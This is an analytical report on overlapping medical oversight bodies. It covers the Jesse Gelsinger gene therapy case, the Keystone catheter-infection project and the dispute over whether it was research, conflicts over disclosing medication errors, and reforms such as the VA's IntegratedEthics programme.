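Gene therapy, by contrast, had too many reviewers. It treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, often using a disabled virus as the carrier, or vector. Researchers usually call it "gene transfer" while still testing whether it works. When scientists learned to combine DNA from different species in the early 1970s, many people worried that altered organisms might escape from laboratories. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974 to advise on these dangers, and the committee later began reviewing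 experiments on patients.

By 1999, a university team with NIH support had to deal with four bodies before and during a gene transfer trial:

| Body | Main concern | Power over a trial in 1999 | Met in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | Science, safety, ethics and effects on society | Advice only | Yes |
| FDA | Safety and trial design | Could refuse or halt it | No |
| IRB | Rights and welfare of the subjects | Could refuse or halt it | Usually not |
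| Institutional biosafety committee | Danger to staff, the public and the environment | Could refuse it | Usually not |

The RAC once voted on every gene transfer trial that NIH oversaw. As experience grew and the early fears did not come true, NIH limited the committee to novel trials in 1995, then took away its power to approve those too in 1997. NIH wanted to stop duplicating the FDA's work. It still required researchers to submit their plans, and the RAC still discussed the unusual ones in public.

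However, the timing of the two reviews no longer worked. Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office responsible for the RAC, told a Senate subcommittee that the FDA had to decide within 30 days while the RAC met only four times a year. Some researchers therefore treated patients in novel trials before the committee had discussed them. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the work of an outside panel, adds that the FDA could authorise a trial before the RAC had seen the plan.

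### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency is an inherited disorder that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia. Babies with the complete form usually die. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, had a milder form that he managed with diet and drugs, although it had put him in a coma in December 1998. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that used an adenovirus, which often causes colds, to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial tested which doses were safe, and the researchers did not expect it to help participants. Gelsinger was the last of 18 subjects and the second to receive the highest dose. He became confused and jaundiced within about 18 hours of the infusion and died four days after it from a massive immune reaction to the virus.

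In *The Gelsinger Case*, Steinbrook describes a long discussion of this trial at the RAC in December 1995, when the RAC still had the power to approve trials. Some members objected to using adults with mild disease, who had more to lose than dying newborns. The researchers had originally planned to use newborns but switched to adults, partly because adults could consent for themselves and partly because a side effect would be hard to recognise in a baby who was already dying. Steinbrook finds both choices defensible.

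RAC members also worried about sending large amounts of the virus straight into the liver's blood supply, so the researchers agreed to put it into the general bloodstream instead. The committee then approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. In 1997 the FDA asked the researchers to go back to delivering the virus directly to the liver, reasoning that it would end up there anyway and that direct delivery was safer. Nobody told the RAC that the FDA had undone a safety condition the committee had set. It is unclear whether using the general bloodstream would have saved Gelsinger.

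The investigations after his death found failures of other kinds:

- On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was not working well enough for him to qualify for the trial.
- Earlier subjects had suffered liver damage serious enough that the trial's own rules required a pause. The researchers did not pause, and they did not promptly tell the FDA.
- They agreed to exclude more people at risk of liver damage, but never made the change.
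- They did not tell subjects about the liver damage in earlier subjects, or that some monkeys had died after very high doses of the vector.

The monkeys that died had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, and monkeys given a dose like his had only minor liver problems, so the deaths are easy to overstate. The consent form did warn that liver inflammation could be life-threatening. But someone deciding whether to volunteer would surely want to know that animals had died and that earlier subjects had been hurt. Gelsinger's father, Paul, later wrote that conversations with one of the researchers had led him to believe the treatment was working.

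Financial interests made all of this look worse. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had founded a company with rights to his discoveries, and he and his family held 30% of it. The company gave the institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee had examined the arrangement closely in 1995 and allowed it with restrictions, such as making Wilson's shares nonvoting. Wilson also chaired the department of Arthur Caplan, the prominent bioethicist who supported using adults. Caplan's advice may have been sound, but it did not come from an independent ethics function.

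The university said that nobody could have foreseen the death, and Wilson denied that money had affected any clinical decision. In 2005 the university and a Washington children's hospital each paid the government just over $500,000 to settle civil charges. Neither they nor the researchers admitted wrongdoing.

### The missing 652 reports

After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked researchers using similar viruses to send their safety data. The researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events over seven years, only 39 of which they had previously reported to NIH, according to Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity. Officials told senators that they had "no explanation", according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*.

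NIH counted any death, hospital stay or similar event, whatever the cause, and many of the subjects were already dying of cancer, so the figure of 652 does not show how many people gene therapy injured. Patterson said most of the events came from the patients' diseases, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known effects such as fever.

Raub (2000), a senior health department official, told the same subcommittee in May that a joint analysis by the two agencies found that researchers had reported adverse events to the FDA properly and on time. Raub was defending the department, and the Pennsylvania team had certainly not reported everything promptly. But if the analysis was broadly right, the FDA already had most of the missing reports.

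NIH and the FDA had set different reporting rules. NIH expected researchers to report every serious event immediately, whether or not it was related to the treatment. The FDA expected sponsors to report urgently only events that were serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment. So if a cancer patient in a trial died of cancer, the researcher might have to tell NIH immediately, while the FDA would accept a report of the death in an annual summary. The FDA could also shut the trial down. NIH could withdraw funding, but its committee, the RAC, had just lost its approval power, and many people told the NIH panel that this had made the RAC's recommendations seem unimportant.

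The law required the FDA to keep its reports confidential, which complicated forwarding them to NIH. NIH had to keep any report it received from the FDA secret too, even though it collected reports to warn other researchers and inform the public. Some sponsors also marked the reports they sent to NIH as confidential. Lurie (2000), in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study*, argued that the quarrel over reporting to NIH missed the real problem, which was that the FDA did not disclose adverse events itself.

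The secrecy mattered because most gene transfer trials were small. One team might see a single case of abnormal clotting and blame the patient's disease, but five teams using the same virus would have noticed a pattern if they could have compared results. Monitoring boards did not fill this gap, since they traditionally watched one large late-stage trial at a time, and 89% of registered gene transfer trials were early safety studies.

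The agencies took about five years to fix these problems. From late 1999, the FDA sent NIH weekly notices of the adverse events it had heard about. In 2000, NIH barred local biosafety committees from giving a trial final approval until the RAC had finished reviewing it, so no patient could join before then. The agencies adopted common forms and definitions in 2001, and in 2004 they opened a shared database where researchers could report adverse events online and anyone could look up trials. A group of RAC members later began meeting every quarter to look for patterns across trials, rather like a national monitoring board.

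The panel that proposed several of these changes had been split. Some members wanted NIH to stop collecting reports because the FDA already collected them. Others wanted NIH to receive every report immediately and publish it with names removed. More reporting would also have risked overwhelming the RAC with reports, as IRBs had been. When a working group proposed that researchers immediately report even minor events if they were unexpected, a RAC member asked whether the committee really wanted that much data, according to the trade journalist Lisa Seachrist.

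### Ending the duplication

Once the reporting was fixed, the overlap between the four bodies was harder to justify. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, whether it still needed the RAC to review individual trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) called the roles of the RAC, the FDA and the local committees "overlapping and arguably redundant". It recommended that the RAC review a trial only if the other bodies could not review it adequately and the trial met at least one of three conditions: it used something never before tried in people, relied on a new and unproven kind of safety test, or involved possible harms that were not widely known.

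Some evidence suggested that the extra review was useful. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) cites an analysis of 53 public RAC reviews between 2000 and 2004. Reviewers' most common concern was who could join the trial, especially the need to exclude higher-risk patients, followed by how quickly doses would rise. These were the weak points of the Pennsylvania trial. But the analysis did not record how serious each concern was, and it covered only trials the RAC had already selected as unusual. It also did not compare them with trials of other new treatments, where a second committee might have found just as much to criticise.

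Some of the duplication came from repeating the same review in different places. Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012) counted more than 100 local biosafety reviews in ten years for HIV vaccines from a single NIH centre in *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*. They worked at the institute that developed the vaccines, so they had reason to want fewer of these reviews. Even so, the committees mainly consider danger to the public and the environment, which can't differ much from one city hospital to the next.

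NIH narrowed the RAC's role in 2016, after which only about 1% of trials went to the committee. In 2019, NIH ended RAC review of individual trials (Finch and Gostin, 2026, *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*). The FDA took the lead on patient safety, and NIH limited its own guidelines to biosafety. Local committees still enforce those guidelines at each research site. NIH has kept updating them, most recently to cover gene drives, which spread a chosen trait through a wild population such as mosquitoes.

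The RAC was also the only one of the four bodies that regularly debated individual trials in public, and it could ask whether society wanted a technology at all. The FDA has no power to judge questions of values, and under federal rules, IRBs are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of research. NIH moved the public debate to a new committee in 2019, but that committee did not review trials, and the government shut it down in 2025. NIH's director said that discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what they were. Finch and Gostin want a properly funded replacement, even though Gostin chaired the Institute of Medicine study that recommended cutting back the RAC.

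### What a single body would have fixed

Some of these failures could hardly have happened inside one organisation. A single regulator might still have changed the decision about how to deliver the virus to Gelsinger's liver, but it would have done so knowingly. It would not have authorised a trial before its own experts had read the plan, and 652 reports could not have gone missing between two agencies.

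A merged body would still have faced the secrecy problems. If the FDA had absorbed the RAC in 1997, one agency would have held all the adverse event reports, but the law would still have stopped it from publishing most of them. Most members of a combined ethics and safety committee would still be unable to see interim results. Merging would help mainly by removing the sponsor as go-between, which a clause in the board's charter could also do.

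Merging ethics and safety could have solved only part of the problem of too many injury reports. A single body with access to the full results could have put each kidney failure in context. But much of the volume came from having 20 IRBs for one trial, and merging the two functions at each hospital would have left 20 committees reviewing the same reports.

The worst failures in Pennsylvania had little to do with the number of review bodies. Each body relied on what the researchers chose to report and needed enough staff to check it, as would any single body that replaced them. In 1998, the office that staffed the university's IRBs had five full-time employees. The university had more than 3,900 studies on people under way in 2000, and by 2005 the office had 23 full-time employees. Federal officials also blamed staff shortages, saying they had relied on scientists' written reports because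 they couldn't spare people for site visits. An inspector from any agency who compared Gelsinger's liver tests with the entry rules on the morning of the infusion could have kept him out of the trial.

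## Why did ethics review and hospital quality work come into conflict?

Everyone involved in the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial agreed that it was research and needed ethics review. Four years after Jesse Gelsinger's death, doctors in Michigan began a project to prevent hospital infections, and a dispute followed over whether the project was research.

### The Keystone project

Patients in intensive care often need a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can get into the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in US intensive care units, causing up to 28,000 deaths. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, had already tried a way of preventing these infections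 at his own hospital. In October 2003, he and Michigan's hospital association began running the Keystone project to do the same across the state.

Keystone promoted five practices, all of which the government already recommended:

1. Wash your hands.
2. Use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes, when inserting the catheter.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant.
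4. Avoid inserting the catheter in the groin if possible.
5. Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

Many hospitals weren't set up to do this. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The organisers introduced a checklist and a cart with all the supplies. Staff were to stop any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Each unit also received its own infection figures every month.

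Of the 108 intensive care units that joined, 103 reported data. Their average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use before the project to 1.4 about a year and a half later. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half the units were reporting no infections in a given quarter. Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66% reduction after adjusting for hospital size and teaching status.

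The project had no comparison group because every unit wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the change. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that a later randomised trial elsewhere in the US found a real benefit from the programme. But when England copied it in more than 200 units, those still waiting to join improved as fast as those already in it. The Michigan result was probably real, though nobody could have been sure of it in 2004.

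### Was it research?

In 2003, the IRB at Johns Hopkins classified the project as exempt from the federal research rules. After the results appeared, someone complained anonymously to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs for the US health department. In July 2007, OHRP (2007) found that the IRB had been wrong to exempt the project.

The documents gave OHRP a good case. The IRB had used an exemption for studies of existing records, but hospitals did not collect the Keystone data until months after the IRB's decision. The IRB application contained hypotheses, and someone had ticked the box for non-exempt research on people on the grant application. The published paper repeatedly called the programme a "study intervention". OHRP concluded that the project had needed proper IRB review, and that Hopkins had failed to ensure the project met informed consent rules.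 OHRP counted both the hospital staff and the patients as research subjects.

Hopkins then told Pronovost to suspend the project, and the hospital association told its hospitals to do the same until an IRB approved it. Hopkins also began checking its other quality projects. OHRP described these steps in letters to Hopkins and the association that November.

The pause may have done less harm than the headlines suggested. It applied to data collection and surveys, according to a later letter, and regulators had not told doctors to stop washing their hands. But the programme worked partly through its monthly figures, so stopping data collection could have weakened it. The units had reported 695 infections a year before Keystone, so a 66% reduction prevents about 38 a month. If the pause had undone all the gains, which is unlikely, it would have led to about that many additional infections each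 month.

The ruling still angered doctors. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, criticized it in the New York Times and told American Medical News (2008) that quality work already faced enough obstacles without new bureaucracies. The Society of Hospital Medicine led a letter-writing campaign to Congress. In February 2008, OHRP closed the case and said the Michigan hospitals could continue without IRB approval.

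OHRP never withdrew its 2007 finding, although this decision looked like a reversal and American Medical News saw in it a new willingness to reconsider whether rules for risky experiments should cover low-risk quality work. In its closing letter, OHRP (2008) explained that the project had "evolved" and that the checklist was now standard care in Michigan, so using it no longer tested anything. OHRP's director, Ivor Pritchard, gave the same explanation in The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research*.

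The letter also said that the original project would likely have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent. This information might have helped hospitals more in July 2007. The biggest change was in tone. In its public announcement, OHRP said it did not want to obstruct minimal-risk quality work and encouraged hospitals nationwide to adopt the programme.

### A rule about purpose

Federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people or hospitals studied. In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS tells hospitals to ask, in order, whether a project is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether HHS funds it or the hospital's agreement with HHS otherwise covers it.

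Risk matters mainly once the project reaches the IRB. These earlier questions aren't directly about risk, although some types of study are exempt because they are usually harmless. If the risk is minimal and the project fits certain categories, one IRB member can approve it without a full meeting. The IRB can also waive consent for a minimal-risk study if the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver.

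Pronovost wrote to OHRP in April 2008 about taking the same five practices to other states. OHRP replied in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) that the question was whether a hospital runs the programme for a research purpose, or whether anyone has "altered or controlled [it] in some way to answer a research question". In this case the answer was no, because the hospitals already believed that the programme worked. The table adds two hypothetical projects at a hospital whose research the rules cover.

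| Project | Danger to patients | Does the project itself need IRB review? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospitals adopt the checklist, partly to find out if it works | Low | Yes |
| Hospitals elsewhere adopt the same checklist because they think it works | Low | No |
| A hospital sends all its heart patients home a day early to free beds | Possibly serious | No |
| A hospital sends half its heart patients home a day early, at random, to learn if this is safe | Possibly serious, for half as many people | Yes |

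The last two rows are the hardest to defend. The British paediatrician Richard Smithells complained in the 1970s that he needed permission to give a drug to half his patients, but not to give it to all of them.

Still, sorting projects by purpose can help identify divided loyalties. Patients usually assume that a doctor chooses a treatment because it suits them. A doctor who also needs 200 people in each half of a study has another reason to choose it, which the patient may not know about. At Tuskegee, the doctors withheld penicillin because the study needed untreated men. A research purpose is therefore a warning sign, and it is fairly easy to spot because researchers write their hypotheses down. A hospital that wants to free beds also has divided loyalties, but no IRB will ask about them.

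### What the rule rewards

A manager who wants to avoid IRB review has a reason to call a project "quality improvement" and to remove whatever makes it look like research. Sometimes this changes only the paperwork, but it does more damage when the manager drops the comparison group, because then nobody can tell whether the project worked.

The English programme's units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's rate. If they had all started together, the health service would probably have declared success. Because they joined in stages, evaluators could see that infections were falling just as fast in units that hadn't started yet. A US hospital group that staggered its own programme to make this comparison would probably need IRB review, because it would seem to be controlling the programme to answer a research question. It probably wouldn't need review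 if it started the programme everywhere at once.

Pronovost worried about the ruling because, as he told Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, he read it to mean that any attempt to collect data would fall under the regulations. HHS guidance now rejects that reading. For example, a group of hospitals can introduce a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, and count the errors afterwards, without doing research. But hospitals had reason to be nervous at the time. When Hopkins rewrote its policy after the ruling, OHRP objected to a sentence saying that evaluating an established programme to improve it is not research on people, commenting that this "is not always true".

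Academic doctors, by contrast, have an incentive to seek review. Many journals won't publish original data from a project that lacks IRB approval, according to *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*. HHS says that a plan to publish doesn't by itself make a project research, but a journal can still reject the paper. So a professor may seek review for a harmless project while an administrator avoids it for a riskier one.

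Hospitals have reviewed very similar projects in different ways. At a US children's hospital, a special quality improvement committee, with the IRB's agreement, approved a project to prevent catheter infections in young cancer patients (*Eliminating Central Line Associated Bloodstream Infections in Pediatric Oncology Patients*). A Chinese hospital sent a comparable project to its research ethics committee, which waived the consent requirement (*Reducing Central Line‐Associated Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*).

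The US government tried to clear up the confusion in 2015 by proposing to exclude certain quality improvement activities from the research rules. It dropped the exclusion from the final rules, explaining in the Federal Register (2017) that it might cause more confusion than it resolved and might hinder quality projects that the rules had never covered. *Learning Health Systems and the Revised Common Rule* (2021) finds that the confusion persists and suggests excluding quality work that poses minimal risk. Hospitals would then have to consider risk when they first decide whether a project needs IRB review.

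### Who should supervise quality work?

Two months before OHRP's ruling, a group convened by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, argued that hospitals should mostly supervise this work themselves. *The Ethics of Using Quality Improvement Methods in Health Care* (Lynn, Baily and colleagues, 2007) treats quality improvement as a normal part of running a hospital. It therefore proposes that the people who already supervise doctors and nurses oversee this work too, and look harder at riskier projects. IRBs would review only projects that are also research, perhaps through a process designed for such projects.

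The group thought quality work could cause harm. Joanne Lynn warned in *Panel lays a framework for ethical conduct in QI* that people who are trying to fix things can still go wrong. *Ethical Requirements for the Protection of Human Participants in QI Activities* (Lynn, Baily and Bottrell, 2007) asks for much of what an IRB would: sound methods, a fair distribution of burdens, and gains that justify the risks.

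The problem with these standards is who would apply them. A manager rewarded for freeing beds is a poor judge of whether patients are going home too early. The children's hospital's committee may be a better arrangement, because its members can know quality work well without having a stake in the project they are reviewing.

Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues, including Pronovost, went further in two linked 2013 papers, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* and *The Research-Treatment Distinction*. They reject the distinction between research and care as a guide to who needs protection. The distinction rests on the assumption that research exposes patients to extra risk and uncertain benefit while ordinary care doesn't. But doctors have never properly tested many ordinary treatments, and a study that compares two common drugs may add almost no danger. They propose seven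 obligations for all of health care, including respecting patients, avoiding unnecessary burdens, reducing health inequalities and learning continuously from care. The seventh is an obligation on patients to contribute to that learning.

The argument depends on people being able to recognise low-risk research in advance, and the SUPPORT trial is a difficult case for it. Its researchers assigned about 1,300 extremely premature babies to a higher or lower range of oxygen, both within what doctors already used. In the lower group 19.9% died before leaving hospital, against 16.2% in the higher group. In 2013, OHRP criticised the consent forms for not explaining the risks to parents. Faden and Kass could reply that their framework would treat any question about the survival of newborns as serious, whatever the project was called, and that without the trial doctors would still be using the lower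 range, unaware of the difference in deaths. Both points seem right. But someone would have to judge the stakes of every project before seeing its results, which is harder than checking whether it has a hypothesis.

Critics of IRB "mission creep" base their argument on IRBs' limited time. Gunsalus and colleagues (2006), in *Mission Creep in the IRB World*, complained that IRBs were spreading into low-risk work and spending their effort on documentation instead of difficult ethical questions. The University of Pennsylvania's understaffed IRBs, for example, had no time to spare for checklists. The critics have had some success, as the 2017 rules state that biography, oral history and journalism about particular people are not research. A biographer must be accurate even if that damages the subject's reputation, so an IRB's efforts to protect the subject would interfere. The rules did not give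 quality improvement a similar exemption.

Defenders of wide review reply that the people running a project are badly placed to judge its risks. Some members of the public who commented on the 2015 proposals wanted researchers to ask permission for every activity the government planned to exclude, and a few cited Tuskegee. In Keystone, a less dramatic example, the organisers surveyed staff about safety on their units, and a nurse who criticised her unit could suffer if her manager recognised her answers. The project had a safety function, a steering committee that was to check for excess risk to patients every year, but the committee might easily have overlooked the risk to the nurse.

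An IRB could have dealt with her problem quickly by requiring anonymous surveys, so reviewing Keystone would have been worthwhile if the review had been light. But in January 2008, the Michigan hospitals were still working through IRB approvals that they hoped to finish by March. HHS allows one IRB to review a project for many hospitals, but each hospital has to sign up to the arrangement. Until hospitals do so routinely, the light review that the defenders are relying on will remain rare in practice.

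### One overdose, three offices

Hospitals also have ethics and safety disputes unrelated to research. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. The patient bleeds and spends three extra days in intensive care, but recovers. He doesn't know that anyone made a mistake.

After a medication error, the patient safety department wants to know how it happened. If two strengths of the drug come in nearly identical bottles, the same error is likely to happen to another patient. The department's staff depend on nurses to report their own mistakes, so they promise confidentiality and try not to blame anyone. A 2005 federal law shields many of these reports and analyses from use in lawsuits, but not the patient's medical record.

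An ethics consultant, if called in, would start with the patient's right to know what happened to his body. The patient may also need the information to decide about his treatment. The risk manager has to notify the insurer, preserve the evidence and prepare for a claim, and may want to control what the doctor tells the family.

The evidence doesn't really support blaming the conflict on risk managers. *Risk Managers, Physicians, and Disclosure of Harmful Medical Errors* (Loren et al., 2010) compared surveys of risk managers and doctors, and found that 70% of risk managers strongly agreed that hospitals should tell patients about serious errors, against 49% of doctors. Risk managers were more cautious about apologising. Given an example of an error, 21% of them favoured a full apology that acknowledged the harm, compared with 39% of doctors.

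Being open about errors may also benefit the hospital. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims at the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits after the hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation. Like Keystone, this was a before-and-after comparison, so claims may have been falling for other reasons, but openness did not lead to a surge in lawsuits.

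The conflict between ethics and safety is harder to remove because the safety team's first loyalty is to future patients and the ethicist's is to the current one. Three weeks after the overdose, the safety team finds that a pharmacist had warned about the bottles a year earlier. The patient would want to know this, but if the hospital tells him, the next pharmacist may hesitate to put a warning in writing, which would make future patients less safe. If the hospital doesn't tell him, its explanation will leave out the most important fact.

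Often no ethicist takes part. *Ethics Consultation in United States Hospitals* (Fox, Myers and Pearlman, 2007) surveyed a random sample of general hospitals and found that 81% had an ethics consultation service, including all of those with more than 400 beds. The median service had handled three cases in the previous year. Fox and colleagues repeated the survey in a study published in 2022 and estimated that consultations nationwide had risen by 94%, to about 68,000 a year. The growth was mostly in large hospitals, and the median was still three. The share of hospitals that formally evaluated their service had fallen from 28% to 19%.

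Many ethical problems probably never reach the committee, although three cases a year might instead mean that staff handle most problems well on their own. Ethics consultants generally wait for someone to call, whereas risk managers and safety staff routinely receive reports of injuries. By the time anybody thinks of calling an ethicist about the overdose, the risk manager may already have decided what the family will be told. Some health systems, including the Veterans Affairs hospitals, have tried to make ethics work less dependent on such calls.

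### Are these turf wars?

The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered a general explanation for disputes like these in *The System of Professions* (1988). He argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, a recognised right to define and handle a kind of problem. They gain it by describing the problem in terms of what they know. Heavy drinking, for example, can be a sin for a priest, a crime for the police or a disease for a doctor. Professions press their claims in the law, public opinion and the workplace. A dispute can end with one group taking full control, the groups dividing the work, or one group being limited to advising another.

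Much of this fits the medical cases. OHRP regarded Keystone as research because it had hypotheses and a study design, while the hospitals regarded it as a way to improve care. OHRP based its claim on the law, and the doctors responded in the New York Times and in letters to Congress. In the end the two sides divided the work, and IRBs kept the projects designed to test something. Similarly, the overdose is treated as a faulty process, a breach of the patient's rights or a potential lawsuit, depending on which office gets the case. Ethics consultants have ended up with an advisory role, which is small in most hospitals.

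But Abbott's theory does not easily explain how the Keystone dispute began. The Hopkins IRB received the project in 2003 and gave up oversight of it by calling it exempt, whereas a group competing for territory should have kept it. IRBs overloaded with injury reports and low-risk studies often have good reason to want less work. OHRP acted because someone complained, and it applied an existing definition.

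The professions on the two sides also overlapped. Most IRB members are doctors, scientists and others who do the work part-time, and the same doctor can review research and run a quality project. In the 2007 survey by Fox and colleagues, about two-thirds of the people doing ethics consultations were doctors or nurses. Pronovost was both a researcher and a quality reformer, which is why his project was so hard to classify.

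In the overdose case, the risk manager's caution about apologising probably comes more from the employer than from professional training. A nurse who moves into risk management keeps her clinical knowledge, but she now answers to someone who worries about lawsuits. If she reported to the head of patient safety instead, she might well give the family's doctor different advice, even though her profession would be the same.

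## What happened when medicine joined or coordinated its reviews?

Reformers in the US and Europe have tried several times to reconnect reviews that medicine had split up. The US government did this for gene therapy by removing a reviewer. The four attempts described here instead kept the reviewers and changed how they worked together.

| Attempt | Joined | Kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal for a single research protection programme (2003) | Information and the final decision | Scientific, financial and ethics reviewers |
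| IntegratedEthics in US veterans' hospitals (2007) | All of a hospital's ethics work, using methods from quality improvement | Patient safety staff |
| UK combined review (pilot from 2018, compulsory from 2022) | Application, questions to the company, announcement of the outcome | Staff and judgement |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation (passed in 2014, covering all trials since 2025) | Application and each country's decision | The assessment, in two parts |

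### Three reviews and one decision

The Institute of Medicine's *Responsible Research* (2003) argued that IRBs had taken on too many jobs. In one meeting, a board might have to check a trial's statistics, a doctor's shareholdings and the wording of a consent form. The institute thought it unrealistic to expect one group to have all those skills. It also worried that scientific questions used up time the board needed for ethical ones, and that sometimes the only person who could answer a technical question was the researcher seeking approval.

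It proposed three reviews. Scientific reviewers would first check whether the study could answer its question and whether it needed a monitoring board, and would send unready plans back to the researchers. A separate committee would examine financial conflicts of interest and decide whether researchers had to disclose, manage or eliminate them. Both groups would send summaries to the ethics board, which would have the final say on whether the study could enrol anyone.

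The heart-failure trial shows why the scientific summary has to reach the ethics board. Suppose the drug cuts yearly deaths by a quarter, from 8% to 6%. With 200 patients in each group followed for two years, the trial has only about a one in five chance of detecting this effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This design flaw is also an ethical problem, because 400 people would be taking a risk for an answer that the trial probably won't provide.

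Some ethicists concluded from cases like this that the two reviews should not be separated. The institute accepted that the reviews overlap and wanted the ethics board to keep considering scientific merit, but after experts had examined it in detail. It also allowed the ethics review to come first in rare and controversial cases, such as transplanting animal organs into people, where there may be little point in perfecting a study's design before deciding whether the study is acceptable.

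The financial review might have mattered at the University of Pennsylvania, where a committee let James Wilson keep his stake in a gene therapy company, with restrictions. Under the institute's plan, the ethics board would have received that committee's reasoning and could have decided that the restrictions didn't protect patients well enough.

The same programme would also be responsible for safety monitoring after approval. Government auditors had reported in 1998 that IRBs' reviews of ongoing studies were "hurried and superficial". A 1975 study of 61 institutions, cited by the Institute of Medicine, had already found that half the boards seldom or never looked at researchers' interim reports. The institute wanted closer monitoring of riskier studies, and agreed with an earlier commission that minimal-risk studies generally didn't need continuing review.

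David Korn of the Association of American Medical Colleges said in *IRBs support IOM recommendations* that the institute's plan to have IRBs hand over scientific and financial reviews would go a long way towards relieving the overloaded boards. Others thought the plan was too soft on universities' own financial interests. Daniel Federman, who chaired the institute's committee, acknowledged this criticism in *IOM’s recommendations call for new name and more focused role for IRBs*. He wanted outsiders on the committees that judge those interests, but saw no practical way to put the committees entirely outside the institution.

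The institute proposed replacing the name "institutional review board" (IRB) with "research ethics review board" because the old name mixes up the institution's interests with those of the people in its studies. It also predicted that the old name would survive because it was already written into the regulations. The federal rules revised in 2018 still use "IRB" and still make the IRB responsible for checking that a study's design is sound.

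The idea of a wider programme was more successful. Many US universities now have a "human research protection program" that includes the IRB and other offices. But the institute wasn't alone in promoting such programmes, and it left their exact structure to each organisation, so a university can adopt the title without changing who reviews what. The institute based its case on argument and on evidence that IRBs were struggling, rather than on a comparison of patients under the two arrangements.

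### Treating ethics as a quality problem

The patient who received ten times his dose of blood thinner might never have met an ethics consultant, because nobody thought to call one. IntegratedEthics, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), was meant to find such problems without waiting for a call. Ellen Fox, the VA health system's chief ethics officer, who also led the national surveys of ethics consultation, told American Medical News that the programme was about "managing ethics the same way you manage health care quality". The VA tried it at 25 hospitals in 2006, launched it in 2007 and extended it to all 153 of its medical centres from early 2008.

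Each VA hospital has a council that oversees three kinds of ethics work, according to the agency's *IntegratedEthics Closing the Quality Gap* (2007). Ethics consultation deals with individual cases. Preventive ethics looks for the causes of recurring problems, and ethical leadership tries to make it normal for staff to raise concerns and act on them.

The preventive team works through six steps, whose initials spell ISSUES. Here is how it might handle medication errors at a hypothetical hospital:

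1. **Identify an issue.** Two families complain that they learned about a serious error months after it happened.
2. **Study the issue.** The team takes 50 serious errors from the safety department's files and finds a record that someone told the patient in only 30 cases. Hospital policy requires it every time. Interviews reveal that doctors expected the risk manager to tell patients, while the risk manager expected the doctors to.
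3. **Select a strategy.** The doctor in charge must now tell the patient within a day, and the safety department can't close its file until the doctor has recorded the conversation.
4. **Undertake a plan.** The intensive care unit tries this for six months.
5. **Evaluate and adjust.** The unit has 20 serious errors, and doctors tell the patient about 18 of them. But nurses report a third fewer minor errors than before, perhaps because they fear what will follow. The team changes the rule so that doctors don't name the nurse to the family.
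6. **Sustain and spread.** If reporting recovers, the hospital adopts the rule on its other wards.

Ethics and safety conflict at the fifth step. If the team had counted only conversations with patients, it would have declared success while the safety department lost reports it needed to prevent the next overdose. The team needs the safety department's figures to notice that loss. The VA kept its patient safety programme separate, so although IntegratedEthics uses the safety staff's methods, it depends on their cooperation for the data.

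It also depends on people having time. VA's *IntegratedEthics in Action* (2010) discusses how hospitals can find staff with enough time and knowledge to lead a cycle. Greater Los Angeles assigned trainee administrators to the work, which helped finish cycles. That seems sensible, since they know how to run projects, although a trainee may find it hard to tell a senior doctor to change.

Consultants record their cases in a shared database. Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation* put the total at more than 18,000, or nearly 120 for each medical centre, though a high total doesn't show that the advice was good. If intensive care doctors keep asking the same question, the database can alert the preventive team to an underlying problem.

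The VA's other measures have a similar limitation. The VA surveys staff about ethical practice where they work, and each hospital fills in a workbook about its ethics programme. According to the guide to VA's *IntegratedEthics Facility Workbook* (2012), its questions assess whether a hospital's approach is comprehensive, systematic, widely used and well integrated. A hospital could do well on all four and still fail to tell patients about errors.

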